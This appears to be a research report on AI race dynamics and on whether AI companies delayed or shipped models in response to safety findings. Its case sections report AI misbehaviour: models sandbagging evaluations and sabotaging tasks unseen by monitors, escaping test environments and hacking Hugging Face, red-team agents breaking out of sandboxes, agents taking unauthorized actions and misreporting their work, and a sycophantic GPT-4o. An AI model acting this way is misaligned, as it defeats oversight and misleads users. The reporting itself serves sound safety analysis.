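"Low hazard" here means low relative to the firms' profit growth, and the firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. If profits are growing quickly, firms may still race despite a hazard that would horrify the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of society's losses. Pacing also depends on where the firms start. When safety is far behind, a leading firm races forever, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would cost too much.

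### What rivals can see of each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see each other to cooperate. The results differ because only the firms can respond to what their rivals do. When teams choose just once, learning that a rival is close behind can only give a team a reason to cut precautions. In a continuing race, a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to notice and do the same, which discourages it from speeding up.

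Fudenberg and Koh check this by letting firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. At intermediate hazards, firms can keep pacing only if the time between development and deployment is short enough, because otherwise a firm that cheats builds a lasting lead before anyone notices. At very high hazards, firms can keep pacing however long the delay, and at low hazards they cannot keep pacing at all. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies, such as METR, could help by revealing progress before deployment.

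In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the hazard. If firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped, or have too little trust that it is the kind that would ever stop, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But at intermediate levels of trust, learning faster can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, because a firm may keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

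*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to field a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win if they are nearly level. On balance, the race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when a small lead in performance gives a much better chance of winning.

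These results all concern information about capability, not safety assurance. But many evaluations measure capability, so when they are published, rivals can also learn how far a developer has got. This could slow a race or intensify it, even if no developer considers what those evaluations imply about safety.

### How much of the speed comes from competition?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how far competition might push developers. In its model, three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and reaching the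 end of the takeoff period earlier improves a lab's chances of winning.

In Gan's baseline, racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. When a common rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and the risk is 5.8%.

In this model, labs under the common rule accept another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which just covers the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing lab requires at least 8.3 points. This is the sum of the same 0.25, another 0.5 because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds for everyone, and 7.5 because of the contest for the prize. Racing labs still respond to danger, but they need a safety benefit 33 times as large to wait.

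The share of the excess risk attributed to the contest depends on which of two causes Gan removes first. Removing only the contest cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is about 65%. Neither the contest nor the labs' failure to count all the hazard they add would produce such a fast race by itself.

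One lab's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If a single lab cuts the share of its computing power spent on research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves 27% of the rule's benefit. The rivals still want the prize, and a catastrophe at either of them would still destroy everyone's stake.

Gan also considers safety audits that do not limit speed, with the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 as the example. In the model, audits that raised the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% would reduce the risk from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. In this model, safety work is therefore well worth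 doing even without a limit on speed, but it reduces the risk far less than it would with one.

The numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to make labs settle on spending half their computing power on capability research, as Gan assumed.

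The model also gives a rough idea of how much a false belief would matter, though Gan does not use it for this. Suppose the 75% version is true but the labs believe the 25% version. Racing labs would want to go faster, but after safety spending they can put at most 95% of their computing power into research. The true risk at that level is 81%, so false assurance adds at most 6 percentage points to their risk. Labs under a common rule would choose a research share of 0.72% instead of 0.06%, more than doubling their true risk from 5.8%. As with the four developers compared earlier, a mistake does proportionately more harm to those who would otherwise have been careful.

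Labs can also stop responding to safety results entirely. With four or five labs instead of three, every lab in Gan's model is at the 95% maximum. A slightly worse safety result would then not slow any of them, because each would already go faster if it could.

### What people did in a simulated race

Decision-makers may not calculate as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them to play rival companies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

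In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step along the track, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Any winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. Players saw their current risk on screen.

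Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

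The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk later, after early results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The gap between this group and each of the others is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in regressions that allow for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. At best, people played somewhat more safely when the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60%, and a further rise to 90% had no visible effect.

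That is a much weaker response than the payoffs justified. In a race of average length, someone who always played Unsafe against an opponent who always played Safe could expect about 109 points with a maximum risk of 10%, 49 at 60% and 12 at 90%. If both always played Safe, each would get 59. The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that score well spread through a population. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, the model predicts that nearly everyone plays Unsafe at 10% and 60% and almost nobody does at 90%. It fits the experimental data best when payoffs have hardly any influence. Competition cannot explain why people responded so little, because the model already includes competition with a rival. Participants may have found the calculation difficult, or not cared enough about £2 to attempt it.

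The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one regression. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, this effect narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

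The effect of falling behind depends more on how the regression is specified. In the most detailed regression, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the regression leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113), and its sign reverses in a simpler version. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each move depends on everything that happened before it.

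They also acknowledge a more basic limit. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken less risk if they had developed the technology alone. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, provide some evidence that competition makes people take more risk. People in them often took bigger risks when doing so improved their standing relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, and when more of the reward went to the winner.

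The game also differed from a deployment decision in other ways. A setback cost one player a small sum and harmed nobody else. Players knew the exact risk from the instructions, so they never had to decide whether to believe a test. A company's leaders have far more at stake and get far more advice, but they can also more easily dispute the evidence. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

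### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), compared with 56% for people.

The best predictor of a person's next move was the opponent's last move, but for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk, even though the Gemini models played Unsafe more often than any of the others. So a competitor can be reckless on average and still respond to risk.

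Pham and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time.

### Can competitors be indifferent to a catastrophe?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors can rationally ignore the risk of catastrophe. Tan models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy it wins everything and the second gets almost nothing, but a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever caused it, so its size does not affect the decision to deploy. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational competitors deploy even though they expect a net loss. The region grows as the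 potential catastrophe gets worse, and Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race.

A simplified race model shows why a developer might ignore risk. Suppose the first developer to deploy ends the race and gains V if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each developer loses D. The probability of catastrophe is q, whoever deploys. A developer that waits while its rival deploys expects to lose qD, while one that deploys first expects (1 − q)V − qD. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − q)V, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The size of D doesn't affect this difference because waiting doesn't reduce the developer's expected loss from catastrophe.

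The size of the catastrophe matters again if the rival would also wait. A developer then loses nothing by waiting, and deploying makes sense only if (1 − q)V is greater than qD. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, mutual restraint likewise becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes competitors who have not started to race, and that in a race already under way each has to assume the other will go ahead.

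According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, but they fit a race in which each developer would stop if the other did better than one in which each would continue regardless.

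The size of the catastrophe also matters if one developer's system is more dangerous than the other's, a case that the simplified version leaves out. Let the probability of catastrophe be q₁ if the developer deploys its own system and q₂ if the rival deploys first. The gain from deploying is then (1 − q₁)V − (q₁ − q₂)D. Suppose a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as winning is good. If both systems carry a 5% risk, deploying gains 0.95V. If the developer learns that its own system carries a 10% risk while its rival's still carries 5%, deploying loses 4.1V, and it should let its rival go first. The developer can therefore disregard evidence that advanced AI in general is dangerous, but not evidence that its own system is more dangerous than its rival's. Most pre-deployment evaluations test a particular system, so they could affect the decision even in a race much like Tan's.

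Winner-takes-all is also an assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the size of the winner's advantage vary, and uses a model of two countries to argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Tan agrees that the prize matters, and proposes closing the suicide region by sharing the prize or making developers liable for the harm they cause.

Overall, this work gives more support to the view that competition raises the level of risk that developers will accept than to the view that it makes them ignore risk. Competitors ignore risk only in extreme conditions, such as when tied teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, or when a rival is certain to deploy something equally dangerous. We cannot use the models to determine whether today's developers are in such conditions, because the prize, the hazard and the rival's intentions are inputs to the models. A developer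 with a very high risk limit may also be hard to distinguish from one that ignores risk, because nobody outside the company will know that the limit exists until a test result exceeds it.

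## Have AI companies held models back because of safety findings?

AI companies have held models back because of safety findings, most clearly in 2026. OpenAI dropped a planned release after the model did badly in internal tests, and Anthropic kept a model from the public for about four months because it was so good at hacking. But most holds have lasted only weeks, and they have usually ended with the company releasing a similar or more capable model under stricter safeguards. Several widely reported pauses followed a security incident or a general decision to be careful, so they are weaker evidence that test results change what companies deploy.

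| Case | What prompted it | What the company held back | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Finding about weapons knowledge | Nothing | No announced delay | Release with stricter safeguards |
| Mythos (Anthropic, early 2026) | Finding about hacking ability | Public release | About four months | Safer version in June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Finding about hacking ability, and an incident | Training, internal use and release | 27 days from finding to release | Release with stricter safeguards |
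| Training pause (OpenAI, September 2026) | Incident | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Finding about behaviour | Release | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later |
| General releases (Anthropic, autumn 2026) | Finding about misuse filters | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | Still on hold on 30 November |
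| Next model (Anthropic, November 2026) | General caution | Start of training | At least six weeks | Training due to start in January |

To interpret these cases, we need to know whether the company had a plan that the finding could change, whether it had already set a release date, and whether it kept to its decision when rivals acted.

### Models that can do too much

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. It added filters aimed at such requests and tightened security around the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched the same day, got only the company's ordinary safeguards. The company, the date and the competition were the same for both models, so the most likely reason for the different safeguards is the different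 evidence about each model. The finding changed the conditions of the release, but there is no sign that it changed the date.

Anthropic went further with Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. It restricted the release in April 2026 and released a safer version in June, which the US government soon forced it to withdraw temporarily. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the June release "deliberately more conservative". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The blog post also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the April announcement, despite the restriction.

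Four months is the longest hold among these cases, and losing a lead matters in a race. But we have only Anthropic's word that it could have released the model in February, since it had announced no date. Anthropic was also well placed to wait. By Amodei's account it was several months ahead, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. A company level with its rivals or behind them might have decided differently on the same evidence.

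On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's written safety policy defines a critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The policy required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, so the government doesn't appear to have requested the delay.

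On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

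The finding about Astra was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for the wider slowdown, including the two-week training halt. The other was an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. That pause was a response to the incident alone, while the extra restrictions on Astra were a response to the test results, since Astra had no part in the incident. Nobody outside the company can tell whether either reason would have been enough to cause the wider slowdown.

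The company released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing the finding. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, while only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of all Astra's tool use, and an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

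OpenAI launched Astra despite finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to, Astra could underperform in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes sabotage a task without the monitors noticing. But the company judged that Astra was less likely to break security and safety rules. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra as by its predecessor.

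OpenAI had not announced a launch date before the finding, so the true delay may have been longer or shorter than 27 days. There is better evidence that the company was not simply copying its competitors. Its announcement of 18 August came days after its main rival, Anthropic, had said publicly that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) draws this contrast.

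If the tests had instead wrongly cleared Astra, OpenAI would still have released it, probably sooner and with weaker isolation, monitoring and access limits. Since the model was going to be released in any case, the harm from false assurance would have come from releasing it weeks earlier and with weaker safeguards. In the earlier formula, dF is close to 1 if "deploy" means ever releasing Astra, and much lower if it means releasing Astra on the original schedule with ordinary safeguards.

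### A model that exceeded its instructions

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a finding stopping a release, because we can compare the outcome with the October launch that Rai reported was planned. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. In the statement, which CBS News quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

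OpenAI named these two areas without saying which tests the model had failed or by how much. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and called for independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said nobody could tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. Both supported the decision, and Baronchelli found it peculiar that people debated it, comparing this to asking whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

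The timing makes race pressure a poor explanation for the hold. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak at the company's annual developer conference the day after the decision, a convenient occasion to present a new model. But the decision also came during a training pause, after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). A release then would have been unusually embarrassing, so the same test results might have led to a different decision in a quieter month.

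OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding back the update, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks and was still a leading model. The defect was also partly a commercial problem, since customers don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then gives a poor account of what it did. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the update back, and we can't tell whether safety alone would have been enough.

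The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. Compared with an October launch, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update. The new model was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, scoring 5.2 points higher on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

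OpenAI released the model eight days after Anthropic's newest models and two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, so it had a competitive reason to release it then. But this was a different model from the one OpenAI had rejected, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to tell whether it did. Even then, as Barez warned, better scores might not mean that the underlying fault was gone.

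### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents used flaws the company had not known about to escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had patched the software and tightened network restrictions. The company resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

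OpenAI used the time to find and fix real weaknesses, so its response was more than nominal. However, most of the evidence that the fixes worked comes from OpenAI itself. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

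Anthropic also slowed down after incidents it reported in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks but disclosed this only at the start of September, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The apparent contrast in August between a cautious OpenAI and a confident Anthropic was therefore partly misleading. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could finish this work.

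An incident is also safety evidence, so these pauses show that the two companies do not ignore danger completely. But a company can dismiss a worrying test score much more easily than a real break-in. A break-in also usually becomes known outside the company, and then customers and governments expect a response. The pauses therefore support the thermostat essay's claim that alarming incidents make companies more careful, but they are weaker evidence that an evaluation team's unpublicized result would have the same effect.

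### Delays without a specific finding

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that the work of preventing harm could keep up. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

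On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and announces steps that Anthropic had taken by itself. Some news reports conflated these steps, but they have different causes.

The best-known step is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern prompted the delay, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Since no finding caused the delay, it is not a responsive decision in the sense used here. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

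The pause on general releases got less attention but is better evidence, because a finding about safeguards changed launch plans and Anthropic stated a condition for ending the hold. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell short of what it thinks more capable models need. It had also delayed full use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Johnson quotes both passages in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But Anthropic did not say which models it had delayed or what their launch dates had been.

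The remaining step is a rule for future models that push the frontier forward. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each one for capability research, but can use it immediately for alignment, security and safety research. The rule is an experiment and applies regardless of test results. It could still make decisions more responsive to safety findings by giving evaluators two weeks to find a problem before Anthropic uses the model to build its successor.

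OpenAI had also delayed a model as a precaution in July 2025, when it indefinitely postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety checks. Altman explained that the company could never take the model back once people had downloaded it, according to the Russian news site Rambler. OpenAI had already delayed the launch once, and it had not reported any adverse finding. It released the model the following month.

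Delays at Google, Meta and xAI in 2026 were reportedly due to weak performance or infrastructure, so they don't count as cases of holding a model back because of safety findings. Google did restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, but that was a response to safety evidence only if Google would otherwise have given more people access.

### Publicity and selective disclosure

Sceptics reply that holding a model back can be good for business. *Same Song, New Ticker* compares the timing of Anthropic's warnings with its commercial calendar. Amodei's first essay came ten days before Claude Opus 5.5 launched, and the second came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout, including two new models ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone timed these events. A company that launches something every few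 weeks will also rarely publish an essay far from a launch.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training delay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy it.

A more serious objection is that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company will decide when its security is good enough to start. The one piece of evidence that a date moved is Anthropic's earlier disclosure of a delay of "more than a month" in the documents for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic described the delay there as a risk to investors, because safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. As Tech Trenches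 accepts, this disclosure makes it likely that something was postponed.

Amodei openly wants publicity for good practice. The second essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible conduct attracts recruits, customers and favourable coverage, and rivals then copy it. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts that this makes up for the racing that goes with it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against the company's own interests.

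OpenAI may also have paused in August to keep researchers from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

A company's motive for holding back a model matters less to the argument about false assurance than it may seem. If a company holds back a dangerous model because its staff would resign or its customers would complain, a test that wrongly clears the model still leads to its release, because it removes that pressure. The motive matters more for predicting which evidence will affect the company's decision. A company that cares mainly about its reputation will respond to results that employees or journalists are likely to hear about, and may ignore the same results if it can keep them private.

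Companies also choose which cases to disclose, so the known cases could overstate or understate how much they respond to safety findings. A company has more reason to publicize holding a model back than overruling its evaluators, which would make companies look more responsive than they are. But outsiders won't know when tests lead a company to delay a launch date it never announced, as with the launches that Anthropic pushed back without naming. Nobody can estimate dF from the known cases without a count of the failed tests behind them.

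### How much a short delay achieves

A decision can respond to evidence and still make little difference. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Six weeks is very little compared with that. The group would prefer companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and governments to use the time to negotiate.

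The 14-day wait recurs with every frontier model, so its effect adds up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that such a wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, using the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI research might speed up. The 60-day wait in the title is the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer. It would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the slowdown in that essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström revised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies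 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

By Gould and Bostock's estimates, superintelligence would arrive about five weeks sooner if false confidence led developers to skip a 14-day wait. This limits how much harm false assurance could do through timing alone.

But the estimates concern only when superintelligence will arrive, and a short pause can also affect how well AI systems are protected in the meantime. OpenAI's 11-day pause was long enough to find and close several escape routes. Anthropic's training delay could help a good deal if the company fixes comparable weaknesses by January, but otherwise it could achieve almost nothing. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If the company published the standard it intends to meet, outsiders could judge in January whether it had based its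 decision on the evidence or on the planned end date.

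## Have AI companies gone ahead on thin or adverse safety evidence?

AI companies have often gone ahead on thin safety evidence, and sometimes on adverse evidence. OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of one flagship model into a week and launched an update that made some of its testers uneasy. It also let an internal test continue after an alarm, and a serious break-in followed weeks later. Google and xAI released leading models before publishing any safety report on them. But few of these cases show that the company would have gone ahead whatever the evidence.

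A company that goes ahead despite thin or adverse safety evidence may be indifferent, so that no test result would have stopped it. Its leaders may instead have seen the same evidence as their critics and judged the risk acceptable, in which case a worse result could still have stopped them. Or the test may have been too weak to reveal much, so leaders who would have acted on a warning never got one. False assurance can add to the danger at a company that relies on weak tests, but not at an indifferent one, since it would have gone ahead anyway.

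### Testing to a fixed launch date

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. It was the company's first big chance to apply a recently adopted protocol for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

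A member of the preparedness team, which was responsible for these tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had held practice runs and had human evaluators standing by in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

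OpenAI was therefore going to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests showed, but its leaders had agreed to launch a different version if the results were bad. We don't know whether they would have kept to that agreement with the launch party already planned. Still, the agreement is better evidence of responsiveness than most companies have offered, and it suggests the leaders probably weren't indifferent to the results. The bigger doubt is how much the testers could find in a week.

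In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had even less time. Eight sources told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that the testing had become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes a person testing a model called o3, who said the company wanted it out faster because demand was higher.

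The contrast between months and days may exaggerate the change, since a team can reuse tests built for earlier models. METR's account of its own work is harder to dismiss. METR had three weeks to examine o3 and a related model, using an earlier version than the one OpenAI released, and warned that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal further capabilities or risks. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical".

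Hasty testing can raise the risk even if leaders are as willing as ever to act on the results, and it raises it most at companies that rely on their tests. Suppose that, in the earlier example where one system in ten is dangerous, haste raises the false pass rate from 40% to 60%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 4% to 6% for the developer that releases only after a pass, and from 7% to 8% for the one that deploys by default but stops after half of all fails. It stays at 10% for the developer that deploys regardless.

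A rushed safety test gives leaders false assurance if they don't allow for the rush. With the same 10% false alarm rate as before, 4 of every 85 systems that pass the slower test are dangerous (about 5%), compared with 6 of every 87 that pass the rushed test (about 7%). Leaders who will accept a risk of 6% should release a system after it passes the slower test, but not after it passes only the rushed one. If they treat the two passes alike, they will release a system that is riskier than their own standard allows.

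### Good metrics and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

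OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had liked it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

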